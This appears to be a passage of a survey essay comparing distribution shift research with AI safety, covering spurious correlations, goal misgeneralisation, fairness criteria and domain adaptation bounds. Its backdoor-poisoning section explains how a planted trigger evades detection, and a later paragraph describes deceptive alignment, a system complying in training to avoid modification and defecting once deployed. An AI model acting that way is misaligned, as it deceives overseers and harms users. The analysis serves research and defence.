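# Distribution shift research and AI safety: the problems and methods they share

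## What the two fields study, and the claim that they overlap

Distribution shift is a difference between the data or situations a machine learning model was trained on and those it encounters in use. Researchers in machine learning and statistics study it because a model that does well on its training data often does worse on data from a new source, as when a medical classifier is used at a new hospital. AI safety researchers study how AI systems cause harm that their designers did not intend, and how to prevent it. Some of them study systems that behave well throughout training but badly afterwards. Several authors have concluded from this resemblance that the two fields study overlapping problems and could use each other's methods.

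### Distribution shift and its types

In the standard set-up, a model predicts a label Y (cow or camel, ill or healthy) from an input X (a photograph, a patient's record). The joint distribution P(X, Y) gives the probability of each combination of input and label. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging Distribution Shift and AI Safety*, add a variable E for the environment, meaning one source of data with its own distribution, such as a hospital, a camera or a level of a video game. Distribution shift then means that

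P(X, Y | E = training) ≠ P(X, Y | E = use).

Data from the changed distribution are called out-of-distribution (OOD). If the training data came from several environments, shift means that the model is used in an environment that differs from all of them.

The inequality does not specify what has changed. P(X, Y) factors as P(Y | X) · P(X) or as P(X | Y) · P(Y), and *Adjusted Count Quantification Learning on Graphs* (2025) derives three standard types of shift by holding one factor fixed while the other changes.

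Covariate shift is a change in the distribution of inputs, P(X), while the right answer for any given input, P(Y | X), stays the same. Liu and colleagues give the example of a classifier trained to recognise chairs and bicycles in photographs and then used on paintings of them. Label shift (also "prior probability shift") is a change in how common each label is, P(Y), while the inputs that go with each label, P(X | Y), stay the same. This happens when a model trained in summer to tell flu from a cold is used in winter, when flu is far more common but produces the same symptoms. Concept shift is a change in P(Y | X) itself. For example, a subscriber who welcomed a newsletter last year now marks it as junk, so the same email has a new correct label.

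Much of the work relevant to safety concerns a fourth type of shift, a changing spurious correlation. If most photographs of cows show green pasture and most photographs of camels show sand, the background predicts the animal, but that prediction fails for a cow on a beach. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) calls a correlation spurious when we do not expect it to hold in the future as it held in the past. A spurious feature is one that predicts the right answer in training but not reliably elsewhere. This type overlaps with the other three. The full photograph of the cow on the beach still shows a cow, so the correct label for that input has not changed, and the shift is a covariate shift. But for a model that extracts only a rough outline and a background colour, the odds of "cow" given those two features have changed.

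The types of distribution shift call for different remedies, and some are easier to detect than others. New kinds of input can be detected from the inputs alone. Concept shift can leave the inputs unchanged, and *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) notes that detecting it requires labelled data from the new setting. Operators of deployed systems often have no such data.

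### Ordinary training and a two-cue example

Ordinary training is empirical risk minimisation, or ERM. Given n training examples (xᵢ, yᵢ), it selects the model f that minimises the average loss

(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ), yᵢ),

where the loss ℓ is a number that grows as the prediction gets worse. The method has a good justification so long as new examples come from the same distribution, because the average over a large sample then approximates the expected loss on new data. Nothing in the formula refers to any other distribution.

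Suppose a model uses two cues to classify pictures of cows and camels, with equal numbers of each. The animal's shape indicates the correct label 90% of the time in both training and use. The background indicates the correct label 95% of the time in training but 50% of the time in use. The cues are conditionally independent given the label, which means that for pictures of the same animal, an error in one cue doesn't change the probability of an error in the other.

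The strength of a cue is its log-odds, the natural logarithm of its chance of being right divided by its chance of being wrong. For shape this is ln(0.90/0.10) = 2.20, and for background in training it is ln(0.95/0.05) = 2.94. If the cues are independent and the classes are equally common, the best prediction is the label with the larger total log-odds. When the cues agree, their log-odds sum to 5.14. When they disagree, the label indicated by the background leads by 2.94 − 2.20 = 0.74, so it is right about 68% of the time. A model that minimises training error therefore always predicts the label indicated by the background. Its accuracy is 95% in training but falls to 50% in use, while a rule that uses shape alone is 90% accurate in both.

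The model is also overconfident in use. If it has learned the training probabilities correctly, its confidence is about 99% when the cues agree and 68% when they disagree, but it is right in only 90% of the first group and 10% of the second. Each group makes up half the photographs, so its confidence averages about 84% while its accuracy is 50%. An ordinary test set, drawn from the same source as the training data, would not have revealed these problems, and the background model would have scored higher on it than the better model.

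Now add a second training environment, perhaps photographs from another country, in which the background is right only 80% of the time.

| Cue | First training environment | Second training environment | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shape: share right (log-odds) | 90% (2.20) | 90% (2.20) | 90% (2.20) |
| Background: share right (log-odds) | 95% (2.94) | 80% (1.39) | 50% (0) |

Comparing the two training environments reveals which cue is unstable before anyone has seen deployment data. Merging them loses some of this information. If they are pooled in equal parts, the background is right 87.5% of the time, slightly less often than shape, so ERM would happen to rely on shape. If the second environment supplied less than a third of the examples, the background would be right more often than shape, and ERM would rely on the background again.

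Even equal pooling fails when the stable cue is weaker than the unstable one. In *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021) analyse a case in which the stable cue is right 75% of the time, while the unstable cue is right 90% of the time in one training environment and 80% in the other. Empirical risk minimization on both environments still produces a model that follows the unstable cue. If that cue's correlation with the label then reverses, so that it is right only 10% of the time, the model is wrong 90% of the time.

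Arjovsky and colleagues object to the habit of shuffling data from different sources before training, because shuffling destroys the record of what varied between them. They propose an invariance method, one of a family of methods that favour features whose relation to the answer stays the same across environments. But if the background had been right 95% of the time in both training environments, comparing them would not have shown that it might fail in a third.

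### Goals, proxies and reward models

The safety literature mostly describes systems that act. In reinforcement learning, an agent takes actions and receives a numerical reward, and training adjusts the agent so that it collects more reward. The reward should express the designer's intended goal. A proxy goal is a different goal that correlates with the intended one in training but diverges from it elsewhere. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) compares agents that learn proxy goals to humans, whom evolution selected for reproductive fitness but who mostly care about things like food and love.

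Inner alignment is agreement between the objective developers trained a system on and the objective the trained system pursues. It can fail through goal misgeneralisation, in which a system trained with a correct reward stays competent in a new situation but pursues a goal other than the intended one. Langosco and colleagues trained a game-playing agent to fetch a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When they moved the coin, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Goal misgeneralisation differs from reward hacking, in which the reward itself has a loophole.

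Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) make the definition stricter in *Goal Misgeneralization*. In the new setting, the system must still be capable of the intended task, but its behaviour must fit some other goal instead of the intended one. An agent that gets stuck or acts at random does not qualify. The definition does not require an inner desire or a representation of a goal, only behaviour that an observer can describe as carrying out a task well. It is limited to competent behaviour because an agent that skilfully pursues the wrong goal can do much more damage than one that breaks down, which usually achieves little.

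Shah and colleagues describe this within the ERM framework. Two settings of a model's parameters can score equally well on the training data but differ on the test data. Which one training produces depends on chance and on inductive biases, the tendencies of a model and its training algorithm to favour some solutions over others. The cow classifier is similar, but using the background worked better than using shape on the training data, so ERM favoured the background. In the coin game, going to the end of the level and going to the coin earned the same reward, so the training signal favoured neither.

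In each case, few training situations distinguish the two rules. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) defines a shift as "proxy-distinguishing" if the true goal and the proxy call for different behavior in a small share α of the training levels and a larger share β of the levels in use. The concern is greatest when α is near zero and β is near one. In the photograph example, α and β correspond to the shares of photographs in which shape and background indicate different labels, which are 14% in the first training environment and 50% in use.

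Language models add another component, the reward model. People compare pairs of answers and say which they prefer, and developers train the reward model to predict those preferences, then use its scores to train the language model. Because the reward model is itself trained on a finite sample, it can learn spurious features. If the longer answers in the sample happened to be better, it may give long answers high scores even when the extra length adds nothing. Training the language model on these scores also changes the answers that the reward model has to score, which is a further distribution shift. A language model that then writes padded answers does not show goal misgeneralisation as defined above, because the reward model failed to generalise and gave it the wrong training signal.

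### The claim and its origin

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) is an early and influential statement of the connection. It discusses accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour from poorly designed systems, in terms of practical machine learning, without relying on scenarios about superintelligence. It lists five problems. Harmful side effects and reward hacking arise from a wrong objective. Scalable oversight concerns objectives that are impractical to check often. Safe exploration and robustness to distributional shift can be problems even when the designer has specified the objective correctly. The paper's running example is a cleaning robot. A robot that learned to use harsh chemicals on factory floors may do harm by using them in an office, and one that has never seen a pet may try to wash it with soap.

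Amodei and colleagues want a model to perform well often on the new distribution, and to detect when it is performing badly so that it can act conservatively or ask a person. They describe speech recognisers, trained on clean recordings, that made errors on noisy speech while remaining highly confident. A safety check that relies on a trained model can fail without warning in the same way. They are wary of some standard remedies for the same reason. For example, one can correct for covariate shift by giving more weight to training examples that resemble the new data, but this assumes that P(Y | X) has stayed the same, which nobody can test without labels.

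Distributional shift is one of five problems in that list. Benjamin Plaut's *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, a research agenda from the Center for Human-Compatible AI at UC Berkeley, gives it a much larger role. Plaut's general argument is that a system's developers presumably saw no harmful behaviour in training, or they would not have released it. If the system then behaves harmfully in use, the likely cause is some difference between training and use.

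Plaut concedes that the inference depends on how thoroughly developers looked for failures. Some failures were already present in training, and developers either missed them, because they were rare or the testing was poor, or found them and accepted them. A fault that occurs once in a million uses will probably not appear in a test of ten thousand, but it will occur about a hundred times in a hundred million uses, even without distribution shift. Plaut names two further exceptions. Several agents can cause harm together even if each behaves safely on its own, and the technical problems behind privacy seem to him largely unrelated to shift. He presents the framework as one useful perspective among others.

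Plaut also applies the argument to alignment, where the connection is less obvious. He reasons that nobody can observe a system's "true goal" directly, and that goals matter because they predict behaviour. The practical question is then whether a system that behaves well in situations we have seen will also behave well in new ones. On this view, a system that behaves well under supervision and badly without it has undergone a distribution shift, from supervised to unsupervised, though some researchers doubt that this counts as one. Plaut keeps the language of goals as a complement, because he sees a real difference between a system that tries to be safe and fails and one that doesn't try.

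He expects such failures to persist because training data leave some questions open. A robot that learned to make coffee on an uncluttered counter has no evidence on whether breaking a vase is good, bad or neutral. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) states the difficulty in its most general form. For any condition that holds throughout training but stops holding in use, "saferous" can be defined as safe while the condition holds and dangerous otherwise. Every safe response in the training data is also saferous, so the data alone cannot show which of the two the system has learned. This is a logical point, and it does not establish how often real training produces anything like the saferous rule.

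Other recent statements claim less or make a different point. *Learning Theory*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, lists a shift in the inputs, misspecified rewards and failed human oversight as ways a model with a good training loss may come to act unsafely. *Predicting how model propensities generalize out of distribution* (2026) treats alignment as a generalisation problem and adds that bad behaviour after a shift need not involve deception. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) recommends that evaluators count distribution shift as a safety concern in its own right.

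Liu and colleagues make the most formal case for the overlap. They criticize earlier work for treating the connection as an informal analogy, and they claim two definite kinds of link. In the first, methods for a particular type of shift can serve a particular safety goal. In the second, the two problems can be formally reduced to each other, so methods for either can be applied to the other. However, they use "safety" to cover security, fairness, trustworthiness and wider access to AI research, which are quite different from the problem of an agent that pursues the wrong goal.

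The claim has two parts, that the problems overlap and that the methods transfer, and the first could be true without the second. *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?* (2026) gives a reason to treat them separately. An agent's ability to carry out a task often extends to unseen tasks when its ability to do so safely does not. The paper's explanation is that the relation between a task and its safe execution can be inherently more complex than the relation between the task and its execution alone. If that is right, a method that improves performance under shift need not improve safety by the same amount. The evidence on both parts comes from formal definitions and learning theory, benchmark comparisons, experiments on agents and language models, pre-release tests, records of deployed systems, and published debates about terminology.

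## Formal definitions: which problems are the same on paper

Liu and colleagues write problems from both fields as conditions on probability distributions and check whether the conditions match. They look for two kinds of link. The first runs only one way, with a method for handling a shift also serving a safety goal. In the second, renaming the variables turns one problem into the other. How much we can conclude from such a match depends on what the renaming leaves out.

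### The links, and what counts as safety

Liu and colleagues sort shifts by cause into three families: selection bias (which affects what inputs enter the data), spurious correlation, and label shift. Within these families, they match particular shifts with safety problems, and the main pairs follow.

| Cause of shift | Safety problem | How the two connect |
|---|---|---|
| Individual selection bias: some inputs are over- or under-represented | Data pruning (access to AI research) | Scores for weighting examples can often serve for discarding them, and the reverse |
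| Group selection bias: the proportions of groups change | Risk parity (fairness) | Giving small groups more weight brings the groups' losses closer together |
| Environmental change: some features change their relation to the label | Test fairness, calibration, demographic parity (fairness) | Features that are invariant across environments meet a fairness condition across groups |
| Environmental change | Separated representations (interpretability) | Methods for the shift isolate stable features from unstable ones |
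| Environmental change | Inner alignment | Methods for the shift stop a model from relying on an unintended feature |
| Environmental change | Backdoor poisoning (security) | The planted trigger is a spurious feature, so methods can pass in both directions |
| Content change: features change their correlation with one another | Finer separation of features (interpretability) | Methods for the shift decorrelate individual features |
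| Generalised label shift: for a given label, some features keep the same distribution everywhere | Equalised odds (fairness) | Predictions from those features have equal error rates across groups |
| Open-set label shift: use brings classes that were absent from training | Uncertainty estimates (trustworthiness) | Recognising an unseen class requires a measure of the model's uncertainty |

Liu and colleagues place interpretability, inner alignment and uncertainty under trustworthiness. That heading covers four of the table's nine rows, fairness covers three, security covers one, and access to AI research covers one. Inner alignment, the topic closest to the problem of a system that pursues the wrong goal, has a single row.

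The entry on data pruning relies on a broad sense of "safety". Pruning means training on a small, well-chosen part of a dataset to save computation. A pruning method scores each example and drops the low scorers, while a correction for selection bias gives each example a weight. The match is sound because giving an example a weight of zero amounts to dropping it. Lower training costs let more people do AI research, but pruning has no direct bearing on whether the resulting model behaves well.

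Treating fairness as part of safety also combines safety with ethics, and few researchers work across both. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* analyses 6,442 papers from twelve machine learning and language processing conferences between 2020 and 2025, and finds that over 80% of collaborations stay within either safety or ethics. A correct proof that a shift method delivers fairness may therefore have little bearing on the problems most safety researchers work on.

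Group selection bias gives a simple example of a one-way link. Suppose 90% of the training examples come from one group and 10% from another, and a model errs on 5% of the large group and 30% of the small one. Its average error in training is 7.5%. If the two groups are equally common in use, the average rises to 17.5%, although the model does no worse on either group than before. Risk parity is the fairness condition that the expected loss be the same for every value r of a protected attribute R, such as race or sex:

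E[ℓ(f(X), Y) | R = r₁] = E[ℓ(f(X), Y) | R = r₂].

Giving the small group more weight in training usually narrows the gap, so it helps with both the shift and the unfairness. It does not guarantee parity, and Liu and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy on the worst group often stays below the average. The remaining gap may be justified. If one group's labels are so noisy that no model can get below 10% error on it, while 2% is possible on the other, the errors can be equal only if the model is deliberately made worse on the easier group.

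The links to interpretability and uncertainty are also weaker than they appear in the table. Separating stable from unstable features produces two sets of numbers, and a person may not understand either. Liu and colleagues note that researchers mostly judge the separation by visualisations and by accuracy on OOD data, which do not fully measure it. A classifier trained only on cats and dogs has to label a monkey as one or the other, and a high uncertainty score could send the picture to a person instead. This works only if the model gives such pictures high scores, and the cow classifier that relied on the background was badly overconfident in use.

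### Invariance read as fairness

The strongest of the links concerns environmental change. Liu and colleagues define it by two kinds of feature that one can extract from the input. A content feature C(X) keeps its relation to the label in every environment, and an environmental feature Z(X) does not:

P(Y | C(X), E = e₁) = P(Y | C(X), E = e₂) for every pair of environments,

P(Y | Z(X), E = e₁) ≠ P(Y | Z(X), E = e₂) for at least one pair.

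In the photographs of cows and camels, C(X) is the animal's shape and Z(X) is the background. The definition also requires that, in every environment, the best predictor that uses only C(X) does about as well as the best predictor that uses the whole input.

The two-cue example fails this test because dropping the background lowers accuracy by five points in the first training environment. The definition fits cases in which the stable feature is sufficient and the spurious one is predictive but unnecessary. It excludes cases in which the spurious feature improves predictions during training, which is where ERM benefits most from using it.

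An invariance method looks for features Φ(X) that satisfy the same condition as C(X):

P(Y | Φ(X), E = e₁) = P(Y | Φ(X), E = e₂).

Now take a fairness problem. A lender gives each applicant a score S, and Y = 1 means that the applicant repays. A score has test fairness if

P(Y = 1 | S = s, R = r₁) = P(Y = 1 | S = s, R = r₂) for every score s.

If we read "environment" as "protected group" and "features" as "score", the invariance condition becomes test fairness, which means that applicants with the same score repay at the same rate whichever group they belong to. Calibration is stricter and also requires the repayment rate to equal the score, so that 70% of the applicants with a score of 0.7 repay.

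The match extends to the methods. Under squared error, the best prediction from given feature values is the average of Y among examples with those values. If this average is the same in every environment, one predictor is best in all of them. Invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which Arjovsky and colleagues proposed, aims to find such a predictor. When Y can only be 0 or 1, the average also determines the whole distribution of Y, so features allow one best predictor everywhere exactly when they satisfy the invariance condition.

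The equivalence does not always hold after later steps, such as turning a score into a decision. Suppose the lender's features divide applicants into a class that repays 90% of the time and a class that repays 60% of the time, with the same rates in both groups, so the score has test fairness. The lender approves anyone whose chance of repaying is above 50%, which means everyone. If 90% of applicants from one group belong to the better class, and only 10% from the other, approved borrowers repay 87% of the time in the first group and 63% in the second, so the decision does not have test fairness.

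An auditor can check test fairness because a lender knows the protected groups in advance and can collect outcomes from each of them. In distribution shift research, the same formula has to hold in an environment from which no data has been collected yet, such as a hospital next year. Showing that it holds in the training environments is only evidence that it will hold in the new one.

### Why the borrowed methods cannot simply be stacked

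Test fairness is a form of sufficiency, which requires that the outcome not depend on the group once the prediction is known. Separation requires that the prediction not depend on the group once the true outcome is known, so that error rates are equal across groups. When both outcome and prediction are yes or no, separation is called equalised odds. Independence, or demographic parity, requires that the prediction not depend on the group at all.

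Liu and colleagues find a counterpart in shift research for each fairness criterion. Methods that keep P(Y | Φ(X)) the same across environments give sufficiency, those that keep P(Φ(X) | Y) the same give separation, and those that keep P(Φ(X)) the same give independence. When base rates differ between groups, combining these methods cannot produce a model that meets several of the criteria at once.

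Suppose two groups each have 1,000 people, and 50% of group A and 20% of group B have the outcome being predicted. A predictor that flags 80% of the people who have the outcome and 20% of those who don't, in both groups, satisfies separation. In group A it correctly flags 400 people and wrongly flags 100, so 80% of its flags are correct. In group B it correctly flags 160 and wrongly flags 160, so only 50% of its flags are correct, which violates sufficiency.

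Alternatively, we can start with a predictor whose positive predictions are right 80% of the time, and whose negative predictions are wrong 10% of the time, in both groups. Each group's base rate then determines its other rates.

| Measure | Equal error rates: group A | Equal error rates: group B | Equal meaning: group A | Equal meaning: group B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True positives flagged | 80% | 80% | 91% | 57% |
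| True negatives flagged | 20% | 20% | 23% | 4% |
| Flags that are right | 80% | 50% | 80% | 80% |
| Negative predictions that are wrong | 20% | 6% | 10% | 10% |

Although the predictor's output means the same thing in both groups, it misses 43% of the actual positives in group B and 9% of those in group A. If being flagged gives access to a loan or a treatment, members of group B have a clear complaint.

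Bayes' rule shows that no cleverer predictor escapes the conflict. Let t be the share of true positives that the predictor flags and f the share of true negatives that it flags. The odds that a flag is right are

(t / f) × (base rate / (1 − base rate)).

The last factor is 1 in group A and 0.25 in group B. If t and f are the same in both groups, as separation requires, the odds are always four times as high in group A. The same factor of four separates the odds that a negative prediction is wrong, which are (1 − t)/(1 − f) times the base-rate term. Both gaps close only if f = 0 and t = 1, so that the predictor makes no mistakes. (A predictor that is always wrong also qualifies, since reversing its answers makes it perfect.)

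Independence conflicts even more sharply with the other two conditions. A perfect predictor flags 50% of group A and 20% of group B, so it violates independence. If P(Φ(X) | Y) is the same in both groups, the overall feature distribution is a mixture of two fixed distributions, one for each label, weighted by the base rate. Changing the base rate from 50% to 20% changes the mixture unless the two distributions are identical, in which case the features carry no information about the label. Liu and colleagues list several shift methods that try to equalise both P(Φ(X) | Y) and P(Φ(X)). With unequal base rates, such a method can only improve on one goal by doing worse on the other, or learn useless features.

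Shift research can avoid part of this problem with an adjustment that may not be acceptable in fairness. If the two groups are hospitals, a model can use features that have equal error rates and then adjust its score for each hospital's base rate, so that a given score means the same thing in both. Few people would object to a doctor considering how common a disease is locally. The same adjustment for protected groups would give two people with identical features different scores because of their race or sex, which many people would call unfair. The mathematics is the same in both cases, but it doesn't determine which condition a lender or a hospital should satisfy.

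### Planted triggers as spurious features

In a backdoor poisoning attack, an attacker puts altered examples in the training data. Suppose a classifier learns ten equally common types of road sign from 10,000 photographs. An attacker adds a small yellow square to 100 of the photographs, ten of each type, and labels all 100 "speed limit". The attacker wants the model to classify ordinary signs well, so that nobody gets suspicious, but to classify any sign with a yellow square as a speed limit.

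Liu and colleagues write Z for the trigger, with Z = 0 when there is none. In the poisoned data,

P(Y = speed limit | Z ≠ 0, E = poisoned) = 1.

On a real road, a yellow square has no bearing on what a sign means. If someone stuck squares on signs at random,

P(Y = speed limit | Z ≠ 0, E = real) = 0.1.

The relation between Z and Y differs between the two environments, so the square is an environmental feature in the sense defined above. ERM learns it for the same reason it learns the pasture behind the cows. A model that identifies every sign correctly but doesn't use the squares gets 90 of the 10,000 training labels wrong (the other ten pictures already showed speed limits), while one that also uses the squares gets all of them right.

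Attackers can also leave the labels unchanged and put the square only on genuine speed limit signs. The square then gives no information about the label beyond what the sign already gives, and the training labels don't determine which of the two the model will use. The coin game has the same ambiguity.

Some defences already use the match. Liu and colleagues describe one that first trains a model to capture the spurious feature and then trains a second on features independent of it. Security researchers look for triggers by searching for the distinctive patterns that poisoned examples often leave in a network's internal activations or training losses. Liu and colleagues suggest that the same search might find natural spurious features that nobody has labelled. They count only a few works that have made the connection so far, so the exchange of methods is mostly a proposal.

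The conditional probabilities leave out an adversary who chooses when the trigger appears. A model that relies on pasture fails as often as cows stand on beaches, while a poisoned model fails whenever the attacker wants it to and hardly ever otherwise. No sign in ordinary traffic carries the yellow square, so the poisoned model may be as accurate as a clean one on any realistic sample, and its average accuracy would not reveal the fault. The formal definition of the attack therefore uses both accuracy on clean inputs and the rate at which the model assigns the attacker's label to triggered inputs from other classes.

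The adversary also removes the differences between training environments that invariance methods use to detect an unstable correlation. If the attacker poisons every data source in the same way, the square predicts "speed limit" perfectly in all of them. If the attacker poisons only one, the square never appears in the others, so P(Y | Z ≠ 0) is undefined there and nothing in the clean data contradicts the poisoned source. An environment with squares on randomly chosen signs would expose the trigger, but the defender would already have to know the trigger to build it.

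Some remedies for distribution shift may make a backdoor worse. Cows on beaches are rare in training, but their labels are correct, so giving them more weight weakens the false link between cows and grass. Photographs with yellow squares are also rare, and they are hard to fit before the model has learned the trigger. But their labels are wrong, so giving them more weight would strengthen the backdoor. A defender wants to remove the kind of example that a shift researcher might want to emphasise. An attacker who learns of a defence can also design a different trigger, whereas the natural correlation between cows and grass does not change in response to a method.

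### Spurious features and inner alignment

For a system with the wrong goal, the most important link is between environmental change and inner alignment. Liu and colleagues take their terms from *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues. That paper calls the training algorithm the base optimiser because it searches through possible settings of a network's parameters. A mesa-optimiser is a network produced by this search that itself searches through possible plans and ranks them by some objective. Inner alignment is the match between the base objective, used in training, and the mesa-objective, which the mesa-optimiser uses to rank plans.

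Liu and colleagues consider a model that should predict Y from X but learns to rely on the spurious feature Z(X). They interpret "predict Y from X" as the base objective and "predict Y through Z(X)" as the mesa-objective. The two objectives diverge when the relation between Z(X) and Y changes, so Liu and colleagues conclude that a spurious correlation can be "a direct trigger of inner alignment failure". Methods that reduce reliance on spurious features should then also improve inner alignment, at least in prediction tasks.

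The argument is weakest in its interpretation. Hubinger and colleagues ask the inner alignment question only about learned algorithms that are optimisers, and they treat the question of when a learned algorithm will be one separately. They also distinguish between being optimised for something and optimising for something. Training has optimised the cow classifier to give correct labels, but the classifier itself can map a green background to the word "cow" without comparing plans or ranking outcomes. By contrast, a planning robot that had learned to value green pasture would look for another route to the grass if someone put a fence in its way.

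A second mismatch would remain even if we called the classifier an optimiser. Predicting Y from X and predicting Y through Z(X) are two ways to reach the same objective, low prediction error. In the two-cue example, the model that used the background did better on the base objective over the training distribution than the model that used shape. Its later failure shows that the objective did not cover the conditions of use, and it is hard to see how the model had adopted a different objective.

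Liu and colleagues also blur the distinction between base optimiser and mesa-optimiser, which would expose the problem if kept clear. They write that the base optimiser "turns into the mesa-optimizer" once it has found an objective that works in training. Hubinger and colleagues use the terms for two optimisers that exist at the same time, the learning algorithm and the network it produces. If the base optimiser could turn into a mesa-optimiser, every trained model would be one, and there would be no question of which models pursue objectives.

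A defender of the link could reply that many researchers use the vocabulary more loosely. The Alignment Forum, a discussion site for alignment research, has an entry titled *distributional shifts* that describes the framework of shift as widely used for robustness problems in AI safety, particularly inner alignment. *AI Alignment* (2023), a survey by Jiaming Ji and colleagues, states that a system's goals may match human intent on its training distribution but not in deployment. This claim does not depend on the system being a mesa-optimiser, and the behavioural definition of goal misgeneralisation from Shah and colleagues does not require internal search either.

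Even so, it requires competence, which one of the survey's own examples lacks. Liu and colleagues describe a driving assistant trained in conditions where traffic jams occur only by day. It learns to associate jams with bright light, then fails to predict or respond to jams at night. As described, the assistant has a faulty cue for traffic, and nothing in the example suggests that it competently pursues some other goal.

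The two problems do share the way training selects a solution. If training produces a mesa-optimiser, its objective has survived because pursuing it scored well in the training environments, just as a spurious feature survives because using it predicted the label there. Varying the environments could therefore remove a wrong objective in the same way it can remove a spurious feature. This makes shift methods reasonable to try on agents, but it is an argument by analogy. Renaming variables cannot turn "relies on Z(X)" into "searches for plans that achieve Z(X)", so the formal match does not show that the methods' results hold for mesa-optimisers.

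The analogy is weakest for deceptive alignment, in which a system recognises the base objective and follows it during training to avoid being modified, then stops following it once deployed. Such a system would behave well in every training environment, so an invariance method that compares those environments would have nothing to penalise. The system would resemble a model with a backdoor that nobody planted, triggered by any reliable sign that training had ended. Liu and colleagues describe research on deceptive alignment as largely conceptual analysis, empirical evaluation and early attempts at mitigation, and they leave applying distribution shift methods to it for future work.

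## Learning theory: what can be guaranteed when conditions change

Giving two problems the same formal definition does not solve either one. Learning theorists try to prove limits on how large a model's error can be on data it has not seen. When the distribution changes, a proof must assume some relationship between the old distribution and the new one, and its guarantee applies only if that assumption holds.

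### A bound on error after a shift

Much later theory builds on a result that Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved for models that give yes-or-no answers. They call the training distribution the source, S, and the distribution in use the target, T. If H is the class of models that the training algorithm can choose from, then every model h in H satisfies

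e_T(h) ≤ e_S(h) + ½ d(S, T) + λ.

The source error e_S(h) is the share of inputs from the training distribution that h gets wrong, and it can be estimated from labelled training data. Any two models in H disagree on some share of source inputs and some share of target inputs. The largest difference between these two shares, over all pairs of models, is ½ d(S, T). Measuring disagreement requires no labels, so the divergence d(S, T) can be estimated from unlabelled inputs from both settings. In practice, researchers train a classifier to tell source inputs from target inputs, and an error rate near 50% indicates little divergence. The last term, λ, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single model in H achieves.

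To prove the bound, let h* be the model that achieves λ. On the target, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. Their disagreement rate is at most ½ d(S, T) higher on the target than on the source. On the source, they can disagree only where at least one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most e_S(h) + e_S(h*). Adding these up gives the bound.

A divergence estimated from finite samples needs a correction, which can be large. The correction depends on the VC dimension of H, the largest number of inputs that models in H can label in every possible way. For a VC dimension of 10 and 10,000 unlabelled inputs from each setting, the correction at 95% confidence is 0.57. It falls to 0.07 with a million inputs from each.

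More data cannot remove the difficulty with λ. In the example of cow and camel photographs, H might contain just two rules, "follow the shape" and "follow the background". In training, shape is right 90% of the time and background 95%, so the rules disagree on 14% of photographs. If they disagree on 50% in use, ½ d(S, T) is 0.36. At least three situations could produce that rate of disagreement.

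| Situation in use | Disagreement | λ | Bound for the background rule | Its actual error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background fails (shape right 90%, background 50%) | 50% | 0.20 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Shape fails (shape right 50%, background 95%) | 50% | 0.10 | 0.51 | 0.05 |
| Both fail (each right 50%) | 50% | 0.55 | 0.96 | 0.50 |

In all three situations, each of the four combinations of cues appears in a quarter of the photographs. An operator with a million unlabelled photographs could not tell the situations apart, yet the background rule is nearly perfect in one and useless in the other two. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) concludes that a term of this kind, which nobody can estimate from the available data, seems unavoidable in such bounds. It describes the term as the prior hardness of the adaptation problem.

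The bound also does little to help choose between models, because only its source-error term depends on h. When the background stops predicting the label, the shape rule has an actual error of 0.10 but a bound of 0.66, which is higher than the bound for the less accurate rule. In the coin game, the agent that pursues the coin and the agent that runs to the end of the level do equally well in training, so a bound of this form would be the same for both.

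Many adaptation methods try to reduce the two measurable terms by learning features that have the same distribution in both settings. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019) show how this can backfire in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*. In their example, source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −½. Target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1½. A model that answers 1 between −½ and 1½ is perfect on both. Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input spreads both sets evenly between 0 and 1. The divergence is then zero, but the correct labels are opposite. Any model that is right about a point in one setting is wrong about it in the other, so its two errors always sum to 1. The alignment has raised λ from 0 to 1, and a model with no source error gets every target example wrong.

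Even a λ of zero may not help much. *Limitations of Post-Hoc Feature Alignment for Robustness* (2021) considers a tighter version of the bound that uses only the disagreement between h and h*, instead of the largest difference over all pairs. If λ is zero, h* is always right, so disagreeing with h* is the same as being wrong. The bound then reduces to target error being at most source error plus the difference between source and target error.

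Labels from the new setting help. Ben-David and colleagues also analyse training that gives weight α to labelled target data and 1 − α to source data. This weighted error differs from the target error by at most (1 − α)(½ d(S, T) + λ), so giving target labels more weight reduces the effect of the shift. It also increases sampling noise, because target labels are usually scarce.

### The vase on the counter

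Plaut's coffee robot faces a more basic version of the same difficulty. It was trained on an uncluttered counter, which did not show it how to treat a vase. Two robots could both make perfect coffee in training, and then one could steer around the vase while the other knocks it over.

Here λ may well be zero, since some robot could both make coffee and treat the vase correctly. The divergence makes the bound useless. If we score each robot on whether it acts correctly, the two robots never disagree in training and always disagree when a vase is present. If every counter in deployment has a vase, ½ d(S, T) is 1 and the bound allows an error of 100%. If only 5% of counters have one, the same pair of robots contributes 0.05 to the bound, but a robot whose error is within that limit could still break every vase it meets.

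Plaut considers three ways around the ambiguity and finds none sufficient. Developers could put vases in the training data, but they cannot cover every object and situation, and some situations do not exist yet at the time of training. They could hope that the robot always generalises correctly, but nothing in its data determines how it should treat the vase. They could supervise it constantly, but there are too few people to do this and they are often too slow, and an AI supervisor could also misgeneralise.

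The argument concerns only what the training data establish. A robot built on a language model trained on text about people's homes may treat vases carefully, because that text is further evidence of how to treat them. But the text doesn't settle other questions, such as whether the owner wanted this particular vase thrown away, so the robot may guess sensibly but isn't guaranteed to be right.

### Requirements as a sample: Aligned-PAC

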